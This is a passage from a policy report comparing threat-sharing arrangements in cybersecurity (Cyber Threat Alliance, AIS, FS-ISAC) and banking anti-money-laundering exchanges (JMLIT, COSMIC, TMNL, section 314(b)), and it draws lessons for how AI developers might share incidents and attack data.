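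Daniel said at the time that the Alliance would refine the formula as it learned what members valued. Later accounts give no weights or threshold. Neil Jenkins, the Alliance's chief analytic officer, writes in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it* that the algorithm encourages members to share promptly and add context. In an undated SC Media interview, *Cyber Threat Alliance CEO and former White House cyber czar*, Daniel describes a weekly minimum in the bylaws. With a weekly total, a small company can more easily make up for a day when it has little to share.

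### What happens to a member that falls short

Members must meet the minimum to get access to all the shared information, according to Jenkins, and the Alliance can expel one that persistently contributes too little. Its 2017 launch announcement also promised that members who contributed more would eventually get more access (The Hans India, 2017). A phone call, then reduced access, then expulsion would be graduated sanctions, which are penalties that increase when breaches are more serious or repeated. But it isn't clear that the Alliance has ever gone beyond the phone call. In a chapter of Ertan, Floyd and colleagues' *Cyber Threats and NATO 2030* (2020), Daniel and his colleague Joshua Kenway say that the rules specify penalties, but the chapter doesn't list them.

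When the Alliance had 26 members, Daniel told SC Media that it had never expelled a member for freeloading or rejected an applicant for failing its criteria. The threat of expulsion may be working, or companies with little to share may not apply. The minimum may also be so low that nearly every member meets it.

The Alliance's figures suggest that the minimum contribution is fairly low. Jenkins reports that members share more than 3.5 million indicators a month, an average of over 3,000 a day for each of as many as 36 members. Under the 2017 formula, that daily average would earn about 16,000 points if all the indicators were new, even without context. A few large companies may send most of the data. Still, the rule probably does more to keep out companies with nothing to offer than to make the big ones share more.

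Even a low minimum improves on the Frontier Model Forum's published terms, because it makes one form of withholding easy to detect. A large security company finds new malware every day, so it cannot plausibly claim to have nothing to report. The Alliance can detect a member that sends too little by adding up its submissions, without investigating what the member knows.

The minimum also helps keep employees from putting off sharing. In Palo Alto Networks' podcast *Frenemies With Benefits* (2025), Daniel says that sharing is usually somebody's fifth or sixth priority at work. A report that the company is below its target gives that person a reason to do it sooner.

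However, a member that has earned its points can still keep its best finding to itself. Jenkins acknowledges that members don't share everything.

### Padding the score

Repeats earn nothing, so a member cannot reach the minimum by sending the same file every day, but it can still pad its score with new material of little value. Under the 2017 formula, 100 trivial new observables earn 500 points, while one that identifies an entire campaign earns 45 if it comes with four pieces of context. The formula therefore still gave too few points to the kind of contribution that had mattered most in the CryptoWall project. A member can also pad the context, since adding a vague label such as "financial sector" would triple the score of a bare observable.

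The Alliance relies partly on reputation to stop members padding their contributions. It tags every submission with the name of the company that sent it, so the other members know who is sending poor material, and their analysts meet regularly. This probably deters padding better than any formula could. If AI developers removed names from capability reports to avoid telling rivals who was ahead, they would also lose this check on quality. The coordinating body could address this by scoring each report before removing the name.

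AMTSO, an industry body that sets standards for testing anti-malware products, runs a similar exchange and still counts samples. AMTSO's *RTTL whitepaper* (2025) asks members for at least 200 new malicious samples a day in return for access to the feed. Its staff contact contributors who send low-value samples, and AMTSO reports that about 90% of submissions prove to be malicious. Counting may therefore work fairly well if someone checks the samples. But a malicious sample can still be of little use, a problem the Alliance was trying to solve by giving points for context.

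### Sharing research before publication

Members also send each other blog posts and research papers, usually 24 to 72 hours before publishing them, and the recipients use the time to protect their customers. Members shared more than 215 this way in the first years after May 2018, according to Jenkins. Michael Sikorski, a Palo Alto Networks executive who sits on the Alliance's board, says in the podcast that other attackers start copying a technique within about 48 to 72 hours of publication, so a few days' warning is useful. The warning also means he doesn't first hear about a competitor's discovery from his own bosses.

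A recipient could break the embargo by publishing the finding first. Daniel says everyone knows that if a member did this, "that's toast". He doesn't say whether the offender would lose early access or its membership, but either way it would presumably lose the other members' trust and access to their unpublished research.

This arrangement is easier to sustain than most confidential exchanges. The author is about to publish anyway, so the research only has to stay secret for a few days, and the author still gets the press coverage. A competitor that scoops the research does so under its own name, which is easier to trace than a quiet leak to a customer. An AI developer could use the same arrangement for a jailbreak it planned to publish, but a report on an unreleased model's abilities may have to stay secret for months, and a rival can exploit it without publishing anything.

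### Evidence that the exchange works

According to SiliconANGLE (2018), members were sharing more than 65,000 packages of threat data a day in April 2018. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* (2017) reports that many members found 40–50% of the data was new to them, which suggests that Howard exaggerated when he said they all had the same intelligence. One shared sample allowed a member to build protections that stopped attacks on 29 organisations.

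The best-known example is WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017. Security companies assumed that infected emails were spreading it and were searching for them. On a call arranged by the Alliance, members learned that none of them had found any, so they started looking for another route. Daniel estimated in the SC Media interview that this cut 24 to 72 hours from the response. Reporting that they had found no infected emails was valuable, but it would have earned members no points under the 2017 formula.

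All these figures come from the Alliance or its members. There seems to be no independent assessment, and one would be hard to carry out. Palo Alto Networks reported that after the CryptoWall project, members could not measure how many attacks their new protections had stopped, because each company described attacks in its own terms and customers limited what data they sent back. The volume figures show that members comply with the rule, but they provide little evidence of how much safer anyone is.

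### Why a quota would misfire on AI incidents

The Alliance's rule works because malware is plentiful. Serious AI incidents are much rarer, and a careful developer should have fewer of them than a careless one.

Suppose a club required each developer to report two incidents a quarter. A careful company averages one incident a quarter and a careless one averages six, and the incidents occur independently. The careful company would miss this quota in about 74% of quarters, even if it reported everything. The careless company would have too few incidents in only about 2% of quarters, and in a typical quarter it could report its two mildest and hide the other four. In the earlier model, sharing collapsed if honest members were as likely to lose their seats as cheats. Under this quota, honest members would be far more likely to lose their seats than cheats. The careful company could meet the quota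 by reporting trivia, but that would waste everyone's time.

Awarding more points for more severe incidents would not fix this. It would stop the careless company from meeting the minimum with only its mildest cases, but it would also give the most credit to whichever company had the worst accidents.

AI incidents are also more embarrassing to report than most of what the Alliance handles. Its members mainly exchange evidence of what criminals are doing to other people, and the Alliance discourages them from including details that identify victims. A developer whose agent damaged a customer's system would be reporting its own failure. The Alliance's closest rule is a recent policy on how members discuss flaws in each other's products. A member that publishes research on attacks exploiting a competitor's flaw must warn the competitor first and avoid sensationalism, but the competitor can't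 veto publication. Daniel argues in the podcast that every company's products have flaws, and the one that gloats today may be next. AI developers could adopt a similar policy for incidents, which would make them less embarrassing to report.

A minimum could still work for the attack data that AI developers see all the time. Companies with hundreds of millions of users presumably detect new jailbreaks and suspicious accounts every day, so it would be as implausible for one of them to have nothing to share as it is for a security company. The minimum would have to depend on how many people use each company's models, because a flat number would be trivial for the largest developer to meet and hard for the smallest.

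For incidents, a club could instead require members to report every event that meets an agreed definition, and to sign a statement each quarter if they had none. A careful company with no incidents could then still comply. The other members still couldn't tell at the time whether a statement was true, but if a court case or a former employee later revealed an incident, they would have a signed false statement to act on.

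## Government exchanges and industry centres for cyber threats

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme (AIS), which began in 2016, is free and open to almost any organisation. Unlike the Cyber Threat Alliance, it lets participants receive everything without contributing, and very few contribute. The centres that banks and hospitals run for themselves don't require contributions either, but they choose their members, charge them fees and control how widely each message is shared.

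### An open exchange with few senders

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). Government agencies, companies and foreign organisations can join by signing an agreement and connecting a server to CISA's system. Most of the process is then automated. A participant's server sends CISA a threat indicator, such as the address of a malicious website. Software checks it for personal information and refers doubtful cases to an analyst, who deletes personal details unrelated to the threat. CISA then removes the sender's name and forwards the indicator to the other participants, whose security tools can block the address. One feed goes only to federal agencies and another goes to all participants.

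Government agencies supply most of the programme's threat indicators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), reviews the programme every two years. Only 2 of 188 participants shared any indicators in 2017, and only 9 of 252 did in 2018, according to DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020).

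The earlier model predicts roughly this, because a participant that sends nothing keeps its access, so even a small burden is reason enough not to share. Participants that only receive do little direct harm, since serving one more reader takes CISA almost no extra resources. But a feed with so few senders depends heavily on each of them, as the yearly totals in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) show.

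| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The indicator counts are approximate. CISA adds up the totals from each feed, so it counts an indicator twice if it appears in two feeds. Auditors at DHS OIG (2022) also could not trace the 2019 and 2020 figures to the original records.

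### Why participation and volume fell

In 2021 half the participants left, but the volume shared fell by only 18%, so most of those that left had probably shared little or nothing. In 2022 the number of participants fell by only 15, but volume fell by 92%.

The inspector general examined both declines in a 2024 audit. Volume fell largely because one federal agency stopped sharing, citing unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. The auditors did not name the agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators. They attributed the loss of participants partly to CISA having no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that send data. CISA had also stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation did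 not know the programme existed.

Participation had already halved the year before promotion stopped, so the halt can't explain most of the departures. Some organisations probably left because the information was poor. In the 2020 audit, 11 of the 17 participants that gave feedback said the indicators lacked the context they needed to decide what to do. Two years later, participants complained of false alarms, including warnings about things that CISA later recognised as harmless. The feed was free, but connecting to it and sorting through it took staff time.

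Volume recovered in 2024 because one company, a cybersecurity platform, joined in March and began passing on its customers' data. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the public feed and 83% of those in the federal one, about 4.4 million in each, though these are probably the same indicators counted twice. Without this company, the year's total would have been about 1.5 million. DHS OIG's warning that CISA relies too much on one partner is fair, since the programme had already lost most of its volume once when a single agency left.

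The audits also give some evidence about why organisations hold back, though most of it concerns federal agencies. Some agencies would share only with other agencies, and some were willing to share with American companies but worried about the foreign participants. Others did not want to spend staff time preparing data for outsiders, or thought they had nothing unique to offer. Small agencies and companies could email a report but lacked the staff to convert it into the format AIS uses. None of these reasons involves a competitor gaining an advantage, but that may only reflect who answered. For the 2025 audit, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views and ten replied, all of them private. Those ten found AIS useful, but participants who had lost interest were probably less likely to reply.

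CISA has since added a score showing recipients how confident it is in each indicator, and it plans to recruit particular groups for two-way sharing. Both changes make AIS a little more like the industry centres.

### Industry centres that vet and charge

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) dates from 1999. Its members operate in more than 75 countries and hold $100 trillion in assets, according to FS-ISAC's *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy* (2023).

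FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* restrict membership to regulated financial firms and their trade associations, and FS-ISAC vets each applicant. Security vendors can join on separate terms but cannot access the main alert system. Regulators cannot use the members' channels, except for authorised staff with a specific need, such as protecting the regulator's own computers. FS-ISAC runs a separate forum for central banks and supervisors. A bank can therefore describe an attack to its peers without telling its supervisor at the same time. The Frontier Model Forum's warning about near misses rests on the same concern about disclosure to regulators.

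FS-ISAC sets each firm's dues according to its exposure to cyber risk, which it estimates partly from assets and revenue. Health-ISAC, the equivalent centre for healthcare, has published its full scale of dues, which runs from $2,400 a year for organisations with revenue under $100 million to $95,000 for those with more than $100 billion, with the same benefits at every level.

Sharing is voluntary at FS-ISAC, and many members send no reports. The centre can probably tolerate this partly because those members still pay fees. A small bank that never sends a report helps to pay the analysts who check everyone else's. Large banks also have reasons to keep sharing, because a warning about a fraudulent email does little to help a rival win customers, and a failure at one bank can spread to others. Among AI developers, fees would do much less to make up for a member's silence, because the largest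 developers could easily pay almost any plausible sum and the others want information from them rather than money.

FS-ISAC offers one small reward for contributing. When members apply to join the regional committees that set the sector's threat level, it considers how much they share. It doesn't count public material as a submission unless the member can connect it to something that happened at its own firm, which makes it harder to look active by forwarding news.

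FS-ISAC acts as a trusted third party. It verifies that each report came from a member, then publishes it without the member's name unless the member agrees to be identified. With hundreds of members, the sender is hard to guess. FS-ISAC passes nothing to its government partners without the sender's permission.

FS-ISAC doesn't have senders' names to discourage poor submissions, so it relies on its own checks. Its software and analysts compare technical indicators with earlier intelligence and outside data before it issues an alert. For years AIS also removed senders' names but did far less checking, which may partly explain why its participants complained so much about quality.

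In May 2026, eight US communications companies formed their own closed information-sharing centre. The Cyber Express' *US Telecom Giants Launch Private ISAC to Counter AI-Powered Cyberattacks* links the move to espionage and to attacks that use AI. The centre resembles the Frontier Model Forum more than FS-ISAC does because its members are a few large competitors, but it is too new to show whether they will keep sharing.

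Industry centres also handle some threats that involve AI. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that existing centres already do this work and that the government's proposed AI-ISAC is unnecessary. IT-ISAC has a stake in the matter because it would lose some of its role to a new body.

### Labels for how far a message may travel

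Most of these organisations mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of coloured labels that tell a recipient who else may see the information. The sender chooses the label. At FS-ISAC the labels have these meanings:

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the audience the sender specifies |
| Amber | Staff of the recipient who need to know, and service providers with a contractual duty of confidentiality |
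| Green | Other members, peers, trusted government and infrastructure bodies, and contracted providers, but not the public |
| White | Anyone |

FIRST, the international association of security response teams that maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, revised it in August 2022. As CISA explained, the new version renamed the "white" label "clear" and added "amber+strict", which restricts information to the recipient's organisation and excludes its service providers.

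FS-ISAC treats any unmarked message as amber, which limits how widely it can be shared. This is a sensible default because someone dealing with an attack may forget the label, and it is easier to share a message more widely later than to undo a leak.

The labels on shared information have no legal force by themselves, but FS-ISAC makes them binding through its contracts. Its *End User License Agreement* allows it to end a member's access immediately and keep the member's fees after any violation. The board separately reviews breaches of FS-ISAC's antitrust rules, which ban members from discussing prices, sales or company plans, and it can end a membership and keep the rest of the year's dues. Firms that leave must still obey the labels on what they received, though this doesn't make leaks easier to trace.

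REN-ISAC, the centre for universities and research networks, has a draft procedure that is more gradual. It lists a private apology, a public apology, censure, suspension of particular privileges, suspension of membership and finally termination. A centre can credibly use the milder penalties for something like a careless email. It is hard to know how often any centre applies such graduated sanctions. REN-ISAC's draft keeps all proceedings secret. FS-ISAC sends unresolved disputes to binding arbitration, and neither side may normally reveal even that a case exists.

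The Traffic Light Protocol restricts who can read a message but not how they use it. FS-ISAC therefore adds a rule that members may use confidential information only to reduce risk in their own organisations. AI developers would need a similar rule, because an amber label would let a recipient pass a rival's capability report to the engineers who train its models by saying they need it to build safeguards. A red label would let the sender limit the report to a few named people, but those people might then be unable to get anything fixed.

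### What the 2015 Act protects

A contract among members can't stop a customer from suing one of them or a competition authority from investigating them all. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses these risks with a safe harbour that protects companies that share information within set conditions.

The Act protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring their own systems or sharing threat indicators, if they follow its rules. Competitors may exchange indicators and defensive measures without antitrust liability. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the Act creates no duty to share information or to act on information received. Without that provision, a company might prefer not to receive warnings, in case it was later sued for ignoring one.

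The Act also exempts shared information from federal and state disclosure laws, and a company does not lose legal privilege over a document by sharing it. The Act limits how the government can use the information in regulatory enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025). The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that companies get stronger protection against lawsuits when they share with the government through the Department of Homeland Security's designated channels.

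To qualify for these protections, a company must share for a cybersecurity purpose and first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The Act also protects only certain kinds of information. Its definition of a threat indicator includes methods of defeating a security control, which could plausibly cover a jailbreak that gets a model to write malicious software. A finding that a model can help someone make a biological weapon fits the definition much less well, because it need not involve an attack on a computer system. So the Act's protection is probably weakest for capability reports, which developers already have the most commercial reasons to withhold.

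Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance thinks one could argue that the definitions in the cyber information-sharing law cover much of what AI requires, but he would like Congress to add others, for example for distillation attacks (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, said that uncertainty about liability is a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools voluntarily (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Some members of Congress want to write an antitrust exemption for AI comparable to the one in the cyber law.

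Companies also care about what happens to information they give officials in meetings. Critics of ANCHOR-CI, the government's new advisory council for critical infrastructure, say it lacks the protections of the council it replaced. If they are right, a company might send CISA a malicious address under the Act but hesitate to explain at a council meeting how the attacker got in.

### Did sharing fall when protection lapsed?

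Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and did not renew it in time. Bureaucracy Times reports that the protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Congress then extended the Act to the end of September 2026 and later, in a stopgap funding bill, to 11 December. In early December, the Act was in force but due to expire within days.

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, will accept a long renewal only if it comes with a ban on federal officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The dispute therefore has little to do with how the Act works. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 industry groups have asked Congress to keep that provision.

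Many people had predicted that companies would share less without legal protection, and the lapses offered a chance to test this. The Congressional Research Service wrote that companies might become less willing to share with the government and each other, and that the market for some security services might collapse. Before the first lapse, CISA officials told the inspector general that the volume of indicators in AIS would probably fall. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the industry groups' campaign for renewal, which also relies on predictions.

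Observations are much harder to find. Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing in the absence of a long-term extension, although he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. His view deserves some weight because he wants Congress to renew the Act and so had good reason to mention any fall in sharing. But the members of the exchange he runs are among the companies least likely to stop, because they are under contract, must share a minimum amount and have a commercial need for the data. A hospital that occasionally sent the government a report might have behaved differently, and the inspector general's published counts for AIS end in 2024, before the first lapse.

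The lapses were also a weak test, as the second lasted only three days. During the first, companies could reasonably have expected Congress to restore the protections, and many would have needed more than six weeks to change their legal advice and disconnect their systems. Daniel has noticed fewer alerts from CISA over the past year, but he blames cuts in staff and funding.

Older evidence suggests that legal protection matters less than its supporters claim. FS-ISAC and the Cyber Threat Alliance began before the Act. AIS lost more than two-thirds of its participants and nearly all of its volume while the Act was fully in force. Protection from lawsuits did not make the feed more useful or give anyone a reason to contribute.

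It could still matter a good deal to AI developers. They have only recently begun exchanging information, so their lawyers have no long record of sharing without incident to reassure them. Daniel suspects that uncertainty deters newcomers more than established members. If he is right, a temporary law whose coverage of AI is unclear is likely to discourage developers that have not yet started sharing.

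## Banks sharing suspicions of financial crime

Banks need legal protection to share information because they tell each other which of their customers they suspect of crime, and this is more sensitive than a malicious network address. That protection is older and more settled than the protection in the 2015 cybersecurity Act, and in several countries a regulator or police agency runs the exchange.

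### What one bank can see

Money laundering means making criminal proceeds look legitimate, and a launderer who uses several banks can limit what each bank sees. Suppose a gang sends €100,000 to a small company at each of five banks, and the next day each company pays a supplier's invoice for nearly the same amount. Each bank sees one plausible payment in and one plausible payment out. Anyone with all five banks' records would notice that all five companies paid the same supplier.

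Banks themselves can lose money this way, as a case in the *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) shows. The evaluation is by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and checks whether countries meet them. In 2019 a bank in Singapore alerted the police to a company that was under-invoicing and reporting shipments that did not exist. The police then worked with other banks that had lent to the company. Its former chief financial officer went to prison for 20 years for cheating 16 financial institutions out of more than $469 million. Each lender had presumably examined its own loan and found it acceptable.

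A bank that warns other banks about a customer it suspects takes a legal risk. It owes its customers confidentiality, data protection law restricts what it may pass on, and a customer it wrongly accuses may sue. If the customer finds out about the warning, the bank may also have committed the offence of tipping off a suspect.

Sharing suspicions also carries commercial risks. A bank that asks a competitor about a customer reveals that the customer banks with it, and the competitor may keep a profitable client that the first bank drops as a precaution. A bank can even benefit from saying nothing, because quietly closing a suspicious account passes the problem to a rival. The rival may not want a warning either, because it would then have to investigate or be ready to explain to its supervisor why it didn't.

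Supervisors punish banks for missing criminals, which gives banks a strong reason to cooperate that AI developers mostly lack. In July 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, imposed penalties totalling S$27.45 million on nine financial institutions over a single money-laundering case.

Four arrangements try to deal with these risks in different ways: Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT), Singapore's COSMIC platform, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), and section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act.

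| | JMLIT | COSMIC | TMNL | Section 314(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Vetted firms invited by law enforcement | Six banks, with more to follow | Five founding banks, later others | Any eligible financial firm that registers |
| What starts an exchange | A police case | A customer who shows enough warning signs | Nothing specific, as banks pooled payment data routinely | One firm's suspicion |
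| Who watches | The National Crime Agency | The banks' regulator | The banks themselves and privacy regulators | The US Treasury, from a distance |
| What a breach costs | Probably exclusion | Action by the regulator | Fines under privacy law | Loss of legal protection |
| What came of it | Arrests and frozen assets | Reports and closed accounts | Closure in 2024 | Reports from about a fifth of registered firms |

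### The police ask the questions

JMLIT began as a pilot in 2015. The National Crime Agency, which leads Britain's work against organised crime, developed it with the Home Office, the City of London Police, the trade body UK Finance and a few financial institutions, according to the agency's *10 Year Anniversary of the UK's Public Private Partnerships*. ADS Advance's *JMLIT marks 10 years* (2025) repeats the agency's claim that no equivalent country had anything like it. The claim may be true of a standing group in which police and banks discuss live cases, though American banks had been able to share suspicions with each other since 2001.

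The taskforce has grown to more than 40 financial institutions, along with several law enforcement bodies and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the banks. Investigators bring a case to the group, brief vetted staff from the member firms and ask what they know about the people involved. The firms then search their records and report back. Section 7 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 allows them to give information to the National Crime Agency without breaching their duty of confidentiality. Agency staff coordinate and develop each referral, and must authorise it before it reaches the banks.

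Under this procedure, a bank does not have to decide whether to tell a rival anything, because it answers the police, who decide who else needs to know. Withholding information is also riskier than in the voluntary exchanges among technology companies. The question is about named people, so a bank that claims to have nothing on one of its account holders has given a false answer, and investigators can later obtain the account records through a court.

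However, the method works best when investigators already have a suspect, and it is much less useful for finding a network that nobody has noticed. Its usefulness also depends on how many cases the agency's staff can prepare.

In the early 2020s, the agency credited the taskforce with supporting more than 950 investigations, which contributed to over 280 arrests and the seizure or restraint of more than £86 million. Member firms had identified over 7,400 suspect accounts and opened more than 6,000 investigations of their own. Of the four arrangements, JMLIT has reported the results that come closest to measuring crime, because police made the arrests and courts or officers had to justify freezing the money.

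### A regulator sets the thresholds

COSMIC (Collaborative Sharing of Money Laundering/Terrorism Financing Information and Cases) lets banks contact each other directly. MAS launched it on 1 April 2024 with the six banks that helped develop it: DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered. It covers the misuse of companies and other legal entities, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

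The law behind COSMIC doesn't allow banks to gossip about anyone they dislike. A customer must first show several warning signs, or "red flags", and the threshold rises with how much the message reveals:

- A bank may request information from another participant when a customer's behaviour raises enough red flags to need explaining. For example, it might ask the bank at the other end of a series of odd payments what it knows about the recipient.
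- A bank may provide information without being asked when the signs are stronger and concern another participant's customer.
- A bank may alert all the participants by putting a customer on a watchlist. This is for the most serious cases, in which the bank has reported the customer to the authorities and is ending or refusing the relationship.

The grading is sensible because a question to one bank does far less damage than a watchlist entry if the suspicion is wrong.

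Banks may share customer information through COSMIC only to detect or prevent financial crime, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bill passed to establish platform for financial institutions to share information* explains. A bank therefore may not use a rival's request to work out which customers to poach. The firm's *MAS consults on proposed digital platform for FIs to share information* adds that participants must guard against unauthorised use and disclosure, and that MAS supervises them and can act against banks that break the rules.

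A fine might not hurt a bank much. FATF found that MAS's penalties for breaches of anti-money-laundering rules were too low for the size of the institutions. The maximum is S$1 million per offence, and a firm that settles without prosecution pays at most half of that. From 2020 to 2024, MAS imposed 15 financial penalties totalling about S$16 million. But MAS also licenses the banks and can restrict their business, so a participant that breaks the rules risks more than losing access to COSMIC.

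The small first group reflects how much the banks have to trust each other. MAS (2024) told Singapore's parliament that sharing affects customer confidentiality and that participants must be able to rely on each other to protect the data. Six banks are a small fraction of the roughly 158 that MAS supervises, although large banks handle much of the business. Ten banks file more than half of the country's suspicious transaction reports. A launderer can still move to a bank outside COSMIC, or abroad. The lawyer Adam Maniam points out in Singapore Law Watch's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched* that laundering often crosses borders, where COSMIC may not help much.

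FATF reports that COSMIC, in its first year, led the banks to file 461 additional reports, covering transactions worth more than S$1.6 billion, and to close 1,152 suspicious accounts. The banks monitored another 91 customers more closely because their behaviour did not yet justify a report. Sharing also exposed two suspicious networks directly, and MAS and the banks found several more through further checks.

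Sharing was still voluntary when FATF published its evaluation in May 2026. MAS has said since the planning stage that it will make some sharing compulsory in higher-risk circumstances, once the banks have dealt with any practical problems. In August 2026 it set a two-year deadline for adding more banks and more types of crime, according to Fintech News Singapore, but the announcement as reported gave no date for compulsory sharing. The expanded platform will allow sharing in significant cases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*.

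Compulsory sharing would be easier to enforce here than in most such arrangements, because the thresholds are already written down. An inspector from MAS could open a bank's file on a customer, count the red flags and check whether the bank sent the message it should have, which could make withholding much easier to detect.

### Pooling everyone's payments

Five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in 2020 to analyse their customers' payments together. TMNL supplemented each bank's own monitoring by looking for patterns that no single bank could identify, according to The Paypers' *Five Dutch banks partner to fight against money laundering*. The banks also worked with the finance and justice ministries, the fiscal investigation service and the Dutch financial intelligence unit.

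The banks supplied TMNL with payment data in which codes replaced names and account numbers. TMNL's software searched the combined data for unusual patterns, whether or not a bank already suspected anyone, and each bank investigated the alerts about its own customers. In the €500,000 example, this could reveal the common supplier even though all five banks thought their own customer looked normal. Pooling also made free-riding difficult, because banks contributed their data automatically instead of deciding each day what to report.

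AML Intelligence (2023) reported that by November 2023 TMNL's founders were opening it to more banks, and that an estimated €16 billion of criminal money passed through the Netherlands each year. How much of this money TMNL detected is much less clear. Its founders described the kinds of network it could find, but it left no well-known tally like those of JMLIT or COSMIC.

The Dutch data protection authority raised the privacy objection early, warning in 2022 that a bill to permit joint monitoring would make mass surveillance by banks possible. Nearly all the payments in such a pool belong to people who are not suspected of anything. Replacing names with codes reduces the danger from a leak, but the banks must be able to reverse the codes to act on an alert.

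The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation then made this objection a legal obstacle. According to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*, the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported in February 2024 that TMNL's method did not comply with the regulation. In July the banks decided that the existing model was incompatible with it and began winding TMNL down. *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024) reported widespread surprise among Europe's financial crime specialists and said the banks would explore a model that the new law would allow. *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR* (Musat, 2024) also covered the decision.

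The regulation allows firms to form partnerships that exchange information, subject to checks by their supervisors, but broadly limits this to customers who present a higher risk or whose risk the firms need to establish. TMNL instead examined everybody's payments to find out who was risky. Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) concludes that TMNL failed but that the new EU rules appear to offer more room for collaboration.

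Most of the regulation applies only from July 2027, so the banks gave up about three years before they had to. They presumably saw little point in spending money on a system with a known end date. The decision suggests that a sharing arrangement can collapse despite its members' full cooperation if they build it before they have a secure legal basis.

If rival AI companies pooled their users' conversations to look for attackers none of them had noticed, they would face much the same objection as TMNL did. Sharing the details of one account that had already triggered several warnings would be closer to COSMIC.

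### Open registration and a safe harbour

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act has lasted since 2001 with far less formal structure. Congress passed the Act after the September 11 attacks, and section 314 created two programmes. Section 314(a) requires firms to search their records when the government asks about a particular suspect, while 314(b) lets them voluntarily share information with each other, according to the Treasury's Office of Inspector General.

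A firm that registers with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, can ask another registered firm about a customer or transaction that may involve money laundering or terrorism. The second firm may decline to answer. A safe harbour protects both firms from liability if they check that the other is registered, use the information only for permitted purposes and keep it secure. A firm that breaks these rules risks losing that protection and being sued by the customer. Firms also must not reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report, even to a firm that helped with it.

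Firms can also share through an association, which may be as simple as a contract among its members. FinCEN allows a company that isn't a financial institution, such as a compliance services provider, to run one, so a neutral body can coordinate the exchange.

Registration is popular. At the end of 2020 more than 7,000 firms took part, including about 4,300 banks and credit unions and 285 casinos, according to FinCEN's *Information Sharing Insights*. Far fewer seem to use it:

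| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms whose reports mentioned 314(b) | 1,033 | 1,236 | 1,523 |
| Reports that mentioned 314(b) | 14,997 | 15,861 | 17,384 |

About 22% of the registered firms filed at least one such report in 2020. These reports made up less than 1% of the roughly 2.5 million suspicious activity reports that US firms filed that year.

This somewhat understates participation. A firm might answer ten requests without filing a report, or file one without mentioning how it got the information. A reply that clears a customer is also useful, but it usually leads to no report. Even so, most registered firms probably share rarely. They stay registered because it costs almost nothing and may be useful later.

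The share is still much higher than in the US government's exchange for cyber threats. A bank that sends a 314(b) request wants the answer for an investigation it is legally obliged to carry out, and it can expect the other bank to need its help later. Because requests are bilateral, a firm can also stop answering another that never replies without cutting off the rest.

The scope of the safe harbour has needed repeated explanation. FinCEN updated its fact sheet on 12 June 2026 to clarify that firms may share information about suspected fraud, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026). If banks still needed that reassurance nearly 25 years after the law passed, AI developers' lawyers will need very clear definitions before relying on a new safe harbour.

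### The regulator as convener and gatekeeper

A government agency that convenes an exchange can give members legal cover, decide who is trustworthy enough to join, specify what must trigger a message, and punish misuse. The agencies behind JMLIT and COSMIC use most of these powers. FinCEN mainly keeps the register and explains the law. TMNL had government partners, but no law secured its central activity, and its members could not fix that by agreeing among themselves.

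Banks accept a regulator in the exchange where they share suspicions about customers, but the same banks keep regulators out of members' channels at FS-ISAC, their own centre for cyber threats. This is probably because a report about a successful cyberattack exposes the bank's own failure, while a report about a suspicious customer mainly incriminates the customer. Banks must report such customers to the authorities anyway.

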